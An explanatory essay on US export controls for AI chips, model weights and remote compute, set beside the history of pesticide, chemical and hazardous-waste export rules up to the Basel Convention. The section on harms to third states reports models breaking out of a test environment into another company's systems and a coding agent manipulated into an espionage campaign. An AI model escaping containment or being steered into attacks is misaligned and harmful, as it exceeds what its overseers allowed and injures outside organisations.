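# Export restrictions on frontier AI models and computing power

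## What is exported, and why states restrict it

Export restrictions on AI are state rules that limit who abroad may obtain frontier models or the computing power needed to train and run them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time; in 2026 they include the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The United States has the most extensive restrictions, which date from October 2022 onwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, administers them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Besides the initial export, the regulations cover re-exports, where someone sends an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, where an item changes hands within a foreign country.

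States restricted dangerous exports long before AI. During the Cold War, Western governments jointly kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. From the mid-1980s, states wrote voluntary codes, and later treaties, on the export of pesticides and hazardous waste. These older rules are a useful comparison because governments keep returning to the same few tools. The comparison can also mislead, because the waste treaties were meant mostly to protect the importing country, while AI controls are meant mostly to protect the exporting country.

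### Models, weights and compute

A developer trains a model by using software to feed it very large amounts of text, images or code. The software measures how far the model's output is from what it should have produced, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, called weights, to shrink the error. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means calculating an output from an input using the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can do this on suitable hardware without the developer's help or knowledge. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reported model sizes have stayed near one trillion weights for three years, though the leading laboratories no longer publish theirs. At two bytes per weight, a model of that size takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

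Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a 10²³ FLOP training run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025 that BIS never enforced, set its threshold for controlling a model's weights a thousand times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

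One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated peak. A thousand of them would finish 10²³ FLOP in 28 hours, but would need more than three years for 10²⁶. To finish 10²⁶ in three months, a developer would need about thirteen thousand chips at full speed, and in practice two or three times as many, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A frontier training run therefore takes a large building full of scarce hardware and a great deal of electricity, but it produces a file that someone could carry through an airport. Much of the difficulty of controlling AI exports comes from this contrast between the hardware and the file. *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since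 2024, so more developers can cross any fixed threshold each year.

### Four kinds of AI export

The most familiar kind of export is a physical shipment of chips. The manufacturer can refuse the sale, the exporting state can refuse a licence, and customs officers in either country can hold the goods. Control weakens after delivery because the buyer may resell the chips or pass them on. When a lawfully exported item reaches a forbidden user or place, officials call it diversion. Since November 2023, US rules have also required a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations that includes China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this applies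 even when the receiving office is in another country.

A model's weights can cross a border as a file. A developer may send them to its own servers abroad, lose them to a thief, or publish them for anyone to download, as with open-weight models. The developer and the state with authority over it can prevent the transfer until the weights are published, but nobody can afterwards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives this as the reason open-weight models have so far not been subject to US licensing. Controls on chips may slow the training of future models, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has.

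Woodward and Rogoyski report one recent measurement of how much capability gets out this way. In July 2026, the British and American government AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced for open release. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed American models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the products customers use may be smaller.

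Many foreign customers receive neither chips nor weights. They send requests over a network to the developer's servers, which hold the weights and return the answers. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which developers released 45 this way, more than by any other route. Reddie suspects that such access is harder to regulate than goods or software. He is surely right about identifying users, since an account need not reveal a nationality. But access is easier to stop than a chip or a published file is to recall. The developer can close an account or switch off the whole model within hours, as Anthropic did worldwide in June 2026 after the Commerce Department demanded, by letter, licences for foreign access to two of its models.

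The remaining kind is a data centre built abroad and rented out. Suppose a company ships chips to Malaysia, installs them there, and sells computing time to a customer in China. The chips lawfully cross one border once. After that, only data and instructions cross, until the customer finishes training a model and copies the weights home. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice, and Epoch AI's 2026 study of chip smuggling still described the arrangement as generally permitted. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, now requires a licence when the customer comes from Macau or a Country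 Group D:5 destination and the amount of compute is large.

More parties can intervene here than in the other cases. The exporting state can act when the chips leave, and the operator can turn the customer away. The host state, where the data centre stands, controls the land, the power supply and the permits. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But there are also more parties to check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so the chip owner, the data centre operator, the company training a model and its eventual users may be in four different countries.

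### How few suppliers there are

Almost all of this trade starts with a handful of firms. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea, with the most coming from OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). "Frontier" models are a smaller group than "notable" ones. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead in the special memory these chips need. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China (October 2026), and that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 (September 2026). By Epoch AI's count, five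 American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the compute behind frontier systems, whereas Epoch AI's national shares measure where chips ended up.

Woodward and Rogoyski call this position a chokepoint, a term they borrow from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for a hub from which one state can cut others off. Hazardous waste has no such chokepoint, because any country with a chemical industry produces it and an exporter refused at one port can try another.

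### Three reasons to restrict an export

A state may restrict an export to protect people in the importing country. For example, a factory might pay a broker to ship drums of used solvent to a port where nobody has the equipment to test the contents or destroy them safely. The factory would save the cost of treatment at home, but the people who live beside the dump would bear the harm.

Denying a capability to a rival is a different purpose, and the main one behind the US chip controls. BIS says it issued its November 2026 rule because certain foreign actors could use computing power based on American technology against US national security, including for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A typical target would be a Chinese company that rents several thousand chips in Malaysia to train a model. The chips harm neither the company, which wants them, nor Malaysia,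 which earns money by hosting them. In the rule, BIS also warns host states that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. A receiving state therefore risks punishment for admitting shipments too readily, whereas the waste treaties gave it the right to refuse them.

Frontier models can also harm people in third states, who take no part in the trade. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into carrying out most of the work of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The victims had no say in who could open an Anthropic account. Accidents can affect outsiders too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, in what the company took for a sealed test environment, had broken into the systems of another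 company, Hugging Face. An export licence would have made no difference, because OpenAI was testing the models, not supplying them to a customer abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recount both cases, conclude that a good part of the near-term risk lies in how developers contain and deploy their models, which export rules affect only indirectly.

The purpose of an export restriction determines whose permission the rule should require. If the export endangers the importing country, that country's informed agreement removes much of the objection, though a ministry may accept hazardous waste for a fee while villagers live with the drums. If the restriction is meant to hold back a rival, the importer's agreement is no safeguard, and only the exporting state can decide. If the export endangers third states, permission from both trading partners still leaves out the people at risk.

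The purposes of export restrictions can also conflict. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, so a state that loses access is more exposed to attack. The restriction then harms that state, which is almost the reverse of the waste trade, where the export causes the harm.

### Four instruments, from information to prohibition

Governments have four basic instruments for acting on these purposes. A drum of pesticide shows how they differ in strength.

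| Instrument | What the exporting side must do | When the drum may leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Tell the recipient what the item is and what dangers or conditions come with it | At once, with a label and a data sheet |
| Notification | Tell a government about the shipment | Once the notice has gone out, whether or not anyone replies |
| Consent | Wait for a government's decision | Only after a yes |
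| Prohibition | Keep the item at home | Never, even if the buyer's government wants it |

US rules on AI chips combine several of these. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule requires exporters to tell recipients that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorisation. According to WilmerHale, the same rule requires a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but lets suppliers notify BIS through monthly reports instead of obtaining a licence when the chips are for American-owned companies there. BIS can also impose temporary export prohibitions on foreign persons who help others evade the rule.

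A US export licence is the exporting state's consent to a shipment, and the law does not make it depend on what the importing state wants. By contrast, the Basel Convention, the 1989 treaty on hazardous waste, requires the importing state to agree in writing before a shipment leaves.

A licence requirement can be nearly a prohibition or little more than a formality, depending on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain semiconductors to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but they now had a real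 prospect of getting one.

None of the four instruments needs a treaty behind it. States often agree on a non-binding norm, meaning a code, guideline or declaration that they endorse without a legal duty to follow it. Other governments may complain if one of them ignores it. Each government can also write the norm into its own statutes, which makes it an offence for a company to ignore it. Some forty states coordinate their controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses in this way, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The members agree on common lists of controlled items, and national agencies issue or refuse the licences.

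*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same structure for AI chips. National agencies would judge each application by the chip's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and the quantity, and could cap how many chips one buyer may purchase. Violators would face fines, suspension of their export privileges, or the loss of chip-design software and firmware updates. These penalties would apply only to companies, so a member government could still license a sale over the objections of all the others.

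## Voluntary codes for hazardous exports, 1977 to 1989

In April 1977 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the sale of children's sleepwear treated with TRIS, a flame retardant found to cause cancer. Manufacturers had used TRIS to meet federal fire-safety rules, and the ban left them with stock they could no longer sell at home. According to *Prior Informed Consent* (Mehri 1988), they shipped about 2.4 million garments to Asia, Africa and South America. Makers of dangerous baby pacifiers sent several hundred thousand of them abroad in the eight months between the announcement of a ban and the day it took effect.

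The pesticide trade was larger and steadier. In 1976 American companies exported 522 million pounds of pesticides, 29 percent of which were not approved for use in the United States. About a fifth of the unapproved pesticides, some 30 million pounds, had lost their approval because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled it over health risks. Mehri also cites a 1973 World Health Organization estimate that pesticides poisoned about 250,000 people a year, 6,700 of them fatally. That estimate covers all pesticides, so it does not measure the harm done by the banned ones.

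At a 1977 meeting of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the Kenyan minister J. C. Kiano proposed prohibiting the export of any product that had not been fully tested and widely used in its country of origin, according to *Hazardous Products* (Berk, 1980). The US Congress chose instead to notify foreign governments of hazardous exports and let them decide for themselves, and it amended the consumer-product and pesticide laws to do so in 1978. The House committee that had investigated the trade accepted that the United States was responsible for the safety of what it sold, but it also wanted to respect other countries' sovereignty and their different conditions. For example, malaria and other pest-borne diseases were among the main causes of death in many poor countries (Goldberg, 1985), so a health ministry there might reasonably accept a pesticide that American farmers could do without.

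For pesticides, the manufacturer sent a notice to the EPA, which forwarded it to the importing government. According to Scherr's *Reagan to U.S. Exporters* (1982), such notices led South Korea to turn away animal fat contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic industrial chemicals, and Canada to stop a shipment of children's lamps coated in lead paint. Scherr was a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for stricter rules, and he does not say how many notices went unread. The notice did not state the quantity, and it went only to the first country of import, so a re-exported product could arrive unannounced. Congress's auditors had concluded in 1979 that the EPA did not monitor pesticide exports, according to GAO's *Pesticides* (1989). The agency therefore had no reliable way of knowing which exporters had skipped the notice.

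### Carter's order and its revocation

President Jimmy Carter signed Executive Order 12264, on the export of banned or significantly restricted substances, on 15 January 1981, five days before he left office. Most of the order concerned information. It required agencies to improve the existing notices, publish a yearly summary of what the United States had banned or severely restricted, and help develop international systems for warning about hazards.

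The order also provided for export licences, but only for a very small number of "extremely hazardous substances". To qualify, a substance had to pose a serious threat to health or the environment, and its export had to threaten US foreign policy interests. The second condition came from the legal basis for the licences, the Export Administration Act of 1979, which allowed the President to control exports for foreign policy reasons. The Justice Department had advised in *Presidential Authority to Control Export of Hazardous Wastes* (1980) that this power extended to waste. Officials planned to put the substances on the Commodity Control List, whose successor now includes AI chips. Robert Harris, who co-chaired the working group behind the policy, told The Multinational Monitor (1980) that he wanted to target products that were of no use. His example was dieldrin, a highly toxic pesticide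 that he said nobody had shown to work.

Under this scheme, the Commerce Department would have granted a licence only in exceptional cases, and only if the importing country had been fully informed and did not object.

President Ronald Reagan revoked the order on 17 February 1981, thirty-three days after Carter signed it. In *Executive Order 12290*, Reagan (1981) gave only one reason, that the 1979 act should impose "the minimum regulatory burden". He also asked the Commerce and State Departments to review the notices that Congress had required in 1978. In 1982 their secretaries, Malcolm Baldrige and Alexander Haig, recommended abolishing the notices for individual shipments of pesticides and toxic chemicals. They proposed telling foreign governments only about changes in US regulations, with an annual list.

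Baldrige and Haig argued that many developing countries lacked the scientists to use a notice. Scherr replied that this was a reason for the exporting government to do more. He was right, because a ministry that cannot interpret a warning about one shipment will hardly do better with a yearly list and no warning of what is on the way. Baldrige and Haig also argued for allowing exports of unapproved drugs, saying that if American companies could not sell a drug, the customer would buy it elsewhere. This argument is harder to answer. A rule that binds one exporting country may simply move the sale to another, which was a good reason to seek rules that all the exporting countries would follow. The notice requirement survived, and GAO still described it as law in 1989.

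### The pesticide code and the London Guidelines

Campaigners had meanwhile taken the matter to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Many developing countries had no pesticide law at the time, and PAN UK, a group in the Pesticide Action Network, describes in *The Code and JMPM* how the network's activists pressed FAO for a model code. On 28 November 1985, FAO's member governments adopted the *International Code of Conduct on the Distribution and Use of Pesticides* as the annex to a resolution. In Article 1, FAO describes the code's standards as voluntary and addresses them to companies as well as governments, particularly where national law is weak or absent.

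Much of the code concerns how companies sell pesticides. They were to label products for the market where farmers would use them, withdraw any product that no instructions could make safe, and avoid selling small farmers in the tropics products that need expensive and uncomfortable protective clothing. Under Article 9, which deals with exports, a government that banned or severely restricted a pesticide was to tell FAO, which would notify other governments. If companies kept exporting the product, the exporting government was to make sure the importing country's authority received the relevant information, ideally before the first export after the ban or restriction. Later shipments needed no new notice unless something significant had changed.

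An earlier draft had gone further and required the importing country's agreement to such exports, but the negotiators dropped the clause before adoption. Under this principle, known as prior informed consent, a hazardous export may go ahead or continue only in line with a decision the importing state has made after being told what the item is. The American pesticide industry called the idea "inherently impractical, burdensome, and bureaucratic". Mehri thought it the best available compromise between a ban and notice alone.

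On 17 June 1987, UNEP's Governing Council adopted the London Guidelines for the Exchange of Information on Chemicals in International Trade, which extended the notification approach from pesticides to chemicals in general. The guidelines excluded medicines, radioactive materials and some other substances. Governments were to report their bans to a UNEP register in Geneva and inform the importing state when exports of a banned chemical continued.

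UNEP added a consent procedure to the Guidelines in May 1989, and FAO added it to the pesticide code that November. For each listed chemical, the two organisations sent participating governments a summary of its dangers and asked whether they would accept imports, refuse them or allow them on conditions. They circulated the answers, and exporting governments were to make sure that their companies complied. If a government did not answer, its existing position stood, so companies could keep sending it chemicals it had already approved but were not to send any it had never allowed.

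Like the voluntary commitments that AI companies made decades later, the codes carried no penalties. FAO's resolution asked governments to monitor compliance and its Director-General to report on it from time to time. The codes' export provisions applied only after a government had banned, restricted or rejected a product, so they did not cover one that its manufacturer had never submitted for approval at home.

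There is little evidence of what the pesticide code achieved in its first years. In a 1987 survey of Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, cited by Mehri, Hansen and Rengam reported that sellers in Thailand had used unlabelled plastic bags to sell pesticides that were restricted in the United States. American users of the same products had to wear gloves, goggles and a respirator. But the import figures Mehri reproduces from the survey end in 1984, before the code existed, so they are better evidence of the problem than of the code's failure.

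Consent would not have solved the problem everywhere either. Malaysia's Pesticides Board approved the weedkiller paraquat for general use, although several other countries had banned or severely restricted it, so a consent rule would have let the trade continue. More than 1,200 people had died of paraquat poisoning in Malaysia since 1980, including suicides. The board's chairman said in 1986 that it lacked the expertise and equipment to study the effects of widespread pesticide use, and it had not carried out a single study in nine years.

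### Dangerous plants: Bhopal and ILO Convention 174

Companies can also move production of dangerous substances to countries with laxer environmental rules. *Pesticide Exports* describes such moves and cites industry estimates that American chemical firms spent 44 percent less on pollution controls abroad than at home. Lower spending alone does not prove that a plant is more dangerous, since building costs and wages also differ.

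On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted with the methyl isocyanate inside. A cloud of toxic gas spread over the neighbouring districts, killing several thousand people and injuring hundreds of thousands. The American firm Union Carbide held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant.

The international rule that deals most directly with such exports came nine years later and binds the states that ratify it. It is Article 22 of Convention 174 on the prevention of major industrial accidents, which the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted in June 1993. If an exporting state prohibits a hazardous substance, technology or process because it could cause a major accident, it must make the prohibition and its reasons available to any importing country. The convention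 took effect in 1997. India ratified it in 2008, but the United States has not.

Article 22 would not have helped at Bhopal. No US law prohibited the production of methyl isocyanate, and Union Carbide was making it in West Virginia. The Indian government had consented to the plant by licensing it, and wanted the pesticide made in India. The failure was in how the plant was run. On the night of the leak, the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cold was switched off, and the flare tower that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. A single warning at the time of export cannot deal with a danger that depends on how the operator maintains the equipment for years afterwards.

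### The Cairo Guidelines, the Khian Sea and Koko

Waste exporters had a stronger motive than pesticide sellers to hide what they were shipping. A farmer pays for a pesticide and expects it to work, whereas a waste broker earns more by spending less on disposal. By the late 1980s, proper disposal in the United States and Western Europe could cost more than $2,000 a ton, according to Hackett's *An Assessment of the Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements* (1990).

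UNEP's Governing Council approved the Cairo Guidelines on hazardous waste on 17 June 1987, the same day as the London Guidelines. The Cairo Guidelines were stricter on paper because they included consent from the start. The exporting state was to inform the importing and transit states in advance, hold the shipment until the importing state agreed, and satisfy itself that the disposal site could handle the waste safely. But the Guidelines were not binding. They also covered waste only if the law of one of the countries involved defined it as hazardous, and many poor countries had no such law.

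The freighter Khian Sea left Philadelphia in September 1986 with about 14,000 tons of ash from the city's incinerators, contaminated with lead and cadmium. Several countries in the Caribbean and Africa refused the cargo. *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (Chasek, 2023) reports that the crew unloaded 4,000 tons in Haiti in January 1988 and dumped the other 10,000 tons in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans that November. The ship changed its name twice and arrived in Singapore empty. Its papers had described the ash as fertiliser, according to *How to Regulate Our Waste-Full World*, a history by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Even if the papers had been accurate, the Cairo Guidelines might not have covered the cargo, since governments were still arguing in the later treaty talks about whether such ash should be classed with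 hazardous waste. A 1972 convention already restricted dumping at sea, but the Environment & Society Portal's *Waste Governance* notes that it did not cover dumping on land.

Two Italian firms stored drums of leaking chemical waste in a yard at Koko, a small port in Nigeria, for $100 a month. The shipments arrived between August 1987 and May 1988, after UNEP had approved the Cairo Guidelines, and Nigerian officials learned of them in June 1988. Estimates of the total run to nearly 4,000 tons, which would have cost about $8 million to dispose of properly at $2,000 a ton. Hackett, writing two years later, counts 8,000 barrels, and IISD counts 18,000. An ordinary drum holds roughly a fifth of a ton, so the tonnage fits IISD's count better. More than a quarter of the waste contained PCBs, by IISD's account, and neighbours suffered nausea, paralysis and premature births. Nigeria recalled its ambassador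 from Rome and seized an Italian ship. Italy eventually agreed to take the waste back, though other countries turned away the Karin B, one of the ships carrying it.

Other governments had knowingly let the waste in. Guinea-Bissau signed contracts to take American and European waste for $600 million over five years, a sum comparable to its national product, but cancelled them under pressure from its neighbours. In 1988 the Organization of African Unity condemned the disposal of hazardous waste in Africa and demanded that those responsible clean it up. Nigeria threatened to execute people who dumped waste illegally.

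These cases appeared to be a small part of the trade. The mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) produced 80 to 90 percent of the world's hazardous waste in the 1980s. They shipped about a tenth of it abroad, mostly to one another or to Eastern Europe. EPA officials told Hackett that around 85 percent of US waste exports went to Canada. Such shipments could be sensible, because a neighbouring country might have a better furnace for a particular chemical. But UNEP had no accurate figure for the trade, and mislabelled cargoes would not have appeared in the statistics.

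In June 1987, before the scandals over Koko and the ash in Haiti, UNEP's Governing Council approved the Cairo Guidelines and, in the same decision, ordered negotiations on a treaty. The scandals made it much harder for exporting governments to let the talks fail, but in early 1989 delegates still disagreed over whether transit countries should also have to consent. On 22 March 1989, 116 governments endorsed the Basel Convention, which made consent a binding requirement.

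## The Basel Convention of 1989: how consent to a hazardous import works

The Basel Convention took effect in May 1992 and had 191 parties by 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Article 4 contains its central rule: a party must not let hazardous waste leave for another country unless the government there has agreed in writing to that particular import. A government can also forbid all such imports. Once it has told the other parties, they must stop their exporters from sending any.

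### What counts as hazardous waste

The Basel Convention defines waste as anything that people dispose of, intend to dispose of or must dispose of by law. Annex IV lists the disposal operations, which include landfill and incineration but also recycling operations such as cleaning used solvent for resale. A broker who describes a cargo of waste as raw material for a recycling plant therefore still needs the importing government's consent.

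Annex I has 45 categories of waste. Eighteen describe where the waste comes from, such as hospitals or paint production, and 27 describe what it contains, such as lead, arsenic or asbestos. Annex III lists fourteen dangerous characteristics, such as being explosive, corrosive or poisonous. Waste in an Annex I category is hazardous unless it has none of the Annex III characteristics. For example, used solvent from a paint factory belongs to category Y6, and if it gives off flammable vapour at 60.5°C or below, it also has an Annex III characteristic. This rule leaves the exporter of a listed waste to show that it has none of these characteristics, which can be difficult because, according to Annex III, no quantitative tests exist for some of the hazards.

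To reduce such arguments, the parties added two lists of specific wastes in 1998. One names wastes presumed hazardous, such as old lead-acid batteries, and the other names wastes presumed to fall outside the definition. Evidence about a particular cargo can overturn either presumption.

The consent procedure also applies to waste listed in none of the annexes if the national law of the exporting, importing or transit party defines it as hazardous. Each party must report these additional definitions to the convention's secretariat within six months of joining, so that exporters can find out about them. If only the importing country considers a waste hazardous, the importer and the importing state must send the notices. Annex I sets a common minimum for countries that have no waste law of their own. The Cairo Guidelines had left those countries unprotected.

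The negotiators compromised on incinerator ash. They put household waste and the ash from burning it in a separate Annex II, for "other wastes" that are not classed as hazardous but follow the same consent procedure. A party could not lawfully let a cargo like the Khian Sea's leave for Haiti without Haiti's written agreement. The parties have since added most mixed or contaminated plastic waste to Annex II, effective 2021, and non-hazardous electronic waste, effective 2025. The convention excludes radioactive waste that other international rules control, and waste from the normal running of ships.

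### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a paint factory in Zambia wants to send 200 drums of used solvent by road through Botswana to a recovery plant in South Africa. All three countries are parties to the convention.

The factory first signs a contract with the plant, which must specify environmentally sound management of the waste. It then prepares a notification, which goes through Zambia's competent authority, the office the government has named for this purpose, to the authorities of South Africa and Botswana. The form has 21 items, including the reason for the export, the composition and quantity of the waste, the process that produced it, the route, the insurance and the method of disposal. The factory must also pass on the technical description of the plant that it relied on to judge that the waste would be handled safely. The form dates from the 1980s and still has a space for a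 telex number. The parties are working on electronic versions, but Cameroon, which has built its own system, told them in 2025 that it had trouble connecting that system with others.

South Africa may agree, agree on conditions, refuse or ask for more information. Article 6 sets no deadline for its reply, and the drums stay in Zambia until it answers in writing. The lack of a deadline protects a government with few staff from losing its say by replying late, but it can leave dangerous waste in a factory yard for months. Russia has proposed requiring the importing state to reply within 90 days. In May 2025 the parties disagreed about how far this would solve the procedure's problems and deferred the proposal to their next meeting, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists tentatively for April 2027 in Panama City.

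Botswana, as the transit state, must promptly acknowledge the notice and has 60 days to respond. Under Article 6, it may refuse the shipment, and Zambia normally has to wait for its written consent. If Botswana has told the other parties in advance that it does not require written consent, Zambia may treat 60 days of silence as permission. A transit state that has not joined the convention receives a notice but has no veto under it.

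Zambia may let the trucks leave only after it receives written confirmation that South Africa has consented and that the contract exists. A movement document travels with the drums from the factory to the plant, and each person who takes charge of them signs it. The recovery plant must tell the factory and the Zambian authority when the drums arrive and when it has finished treating them.

If that last message never comes, the factory or the Zambian authority must alert South Africa. Article 6 does not provide for an inspection by Zambia, the secretariat or anyone else, so the final confirmation is only as reliable as the company that signs it and the government that supervises that company. A plant could meet the paperwork requirements by accepting payment, burying the drums and reporting the job complete.

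If the factory regularly sends the same kind of waste to the same plant through the same customs posts, the governments can agree to a single general notification that covers up to twelve months. In return, they may ask for the exact quantities or periodic lists of shipments.

### Why the importer's agreement is not enough

A rule based only on consent would have let Guinea-Bissau's government go ahead with its contracts for foreign waste. Article 4 therefore requires the exporting state to refuse an export if it has reason to believe that the waste will not be soundly managed, even when the importing government has agreed. The exporting state cannot transfer this responsibility to the importing state, which must also prevent the import on the same grounds.

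Article 4 also allows an export only if the exporting country lacks suitable facilities, if a recycling industry in the importing country needs the waste as raw material, or if the movement meets other criteria the parties have agreed. Cheaper disposal abroad is not one of these grounds, although an exporter can often claim that a cheap recycling plant needs the waste as raw material.

The weak point is the standard of environmentally sound management, which the convention defines as taking "all practicable steps" to protect health and the environment. This leaves much to the judgment of the official who reviews the file, whose government often wants to be rid of the waste. The secretariat can name consultants to examine a doubtful disposal site, but will not pay them. Since May 2025 the convention's compliance committee has been able to propose that the parties recommend, but not order,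 a halt to exports to a particular country if it has credible information that waste sent there will not be soundly managed.

*Banning Waste Exports*, a law journal article, agrees with critics that the convention has loopholes, vague definitions and weak enforcement, but argues that all international law has such faults. This is a fair defense of the weak enforcement between states. It is a weaker defense of the vague definitions, because the parties could have written specific requirements for disposal sites into the treaty but chose to leave them to later, non-binding technical guidelines.

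### Taking waste back

A lawful shipment can still go wrong, for example if the recovery plant in South Africa burns down while the drums are on the road. Under Article 8, Zambia must then make sure the factory takes the drums back if nobody can arrange sound disposal elsewhere. The time limit is 90 days from when South Africa informs Zambia and the secretariat, unless the countries agree on another.

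Under Article 9, a shipment counts as illegal traffic if any of the states concerned received no notice or gave no consent, if someone obtained consent by fraud, if the cargo does not match its documents in some material way, or if someone deliberately dumps the waste. If the exporter or the producer of the waste is at fault, the exporting state must have it returned within 30 days of learning about the shipment or, if that is impracticable, have it disposed of properly elsewhere. If the importer or the disposal company is at fault, the importing state must deal with the waste. If nobody can establish who is responsible, the states must cooperate to find a solution.

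The Koko case would have met several of these tests, and Italy would have had 30 days to remove the drums. But a dispute about fault could take much longer, and the convention sends such disputes to a court or tribunal only if both states agree. The parties also commit to treating illegal traffic as a crime, and each country writes its own offences and penalties.

Sending the drums back would not have compensated the neighbours who had already fallen ill. On compensation, Article 12 only commits the parties to negotiating a protocol, a separate agreement attached to the treaty. They adopted one in December 1999. The person who notified the shipment would be liable for damage, without proof of fault, until the disposal company takes possession of the waste, and the company would be liable from then on. Both would have to carry insurance. The protocol needs twenty ratifications to take effect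 and has only about a dozen, so injured people must still sue in ordinary national courts, and the defendant is often a foreign company with no assets in their country.

### Non-parties and the United States

Parties may not trade hazardous or other wastes with states outside the convention. Without this rule, an exporter could avoid the consent procedure by shipping to a country that had not joined. The rule also gave governments a reason to join if they wanted to trade waste with parties.

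Article 11 makes an exception for separate agreements whose rules are no less environmentally sound than the convention's. The states involved must report such an agreement to the secretariat but don't need anyone's approval, so in practice they judge for themselves whether their rules meet that standard.

The United States depends on this exception. It signed the convention in 1990, and the Senate consented to ratification in 1992, but Congress has never passed the legislation that successive administrations have considered necessary to carry it out. Yang and Fulton (2016) argue in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes* that doubts about whether existing US law gives the government enough authority have been a bigger obstacle than party politics.

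The United States had its own consent rule. When President George H. W. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate, he noted that the country had been among the first to prohibit hazardous-waste exports without the importing country's consent (Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Under that law, the exporter describes the shipment to the EPA, the State Department forwards the description to the importing government, and the waste cannot leave until that government agrees. A sponsor of a stricter bill called the EPA's part "passive" because the agency drew no conclusions of its own about the proposed export. Basel differs mainly in requiring the exporting state to refuse a shipment it believes will be badly handled.

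EPA's *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste* lists five countries that have bilateral agreements with the United States. Canada and Mexico may both send hazardous waste to the United States and receive it from there. Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines may only send it, according to EPA's *Chapter V*. Presumably these three wanted access to American treatment plants without becoming a destination for American waste. An OECD agreement governs trade with other OECD members, but it covers only waste for recovery, such as scrap from which a plant extracts metal. For the more dangerous wastes on its lists, the OECD agreement requires notice. The exporter may assume consent if the importing country does not object within thirty days of acknowledging that notice, whereas Basel never treats an importing state's silence as consent.

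A consent rule protects an importer much less when the exporting state has not accepted it. The United States never ratified the Basel Convention, so the convention's ban on trade with non-parties does not bind it, and the importing country has to enforce the ban. If an American broker ships a container of mixed plastic waste, which US law generally does not treat as hazardous, the EPA sends no notice, and customs officers in the importing country must recognise the cargo and turn it away.

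### Other treaties, other moments of decision

Under the Basel Convention, the importing government decides whether to accept each shipment. Three later treaties also require its consent, but they differ in when it is given and how long it lasts.

| Treaty | What one decision covers | When the importing government decides | If it does not answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basel (1989), waste | One shipment, or up to a year of identical ones | Before the waste leaves | The waste stays |
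| Rotterdam (1998), chemicals | All future imports of a listed chemical | Within nine months of receiving the official summary | Exports face limits for one year |
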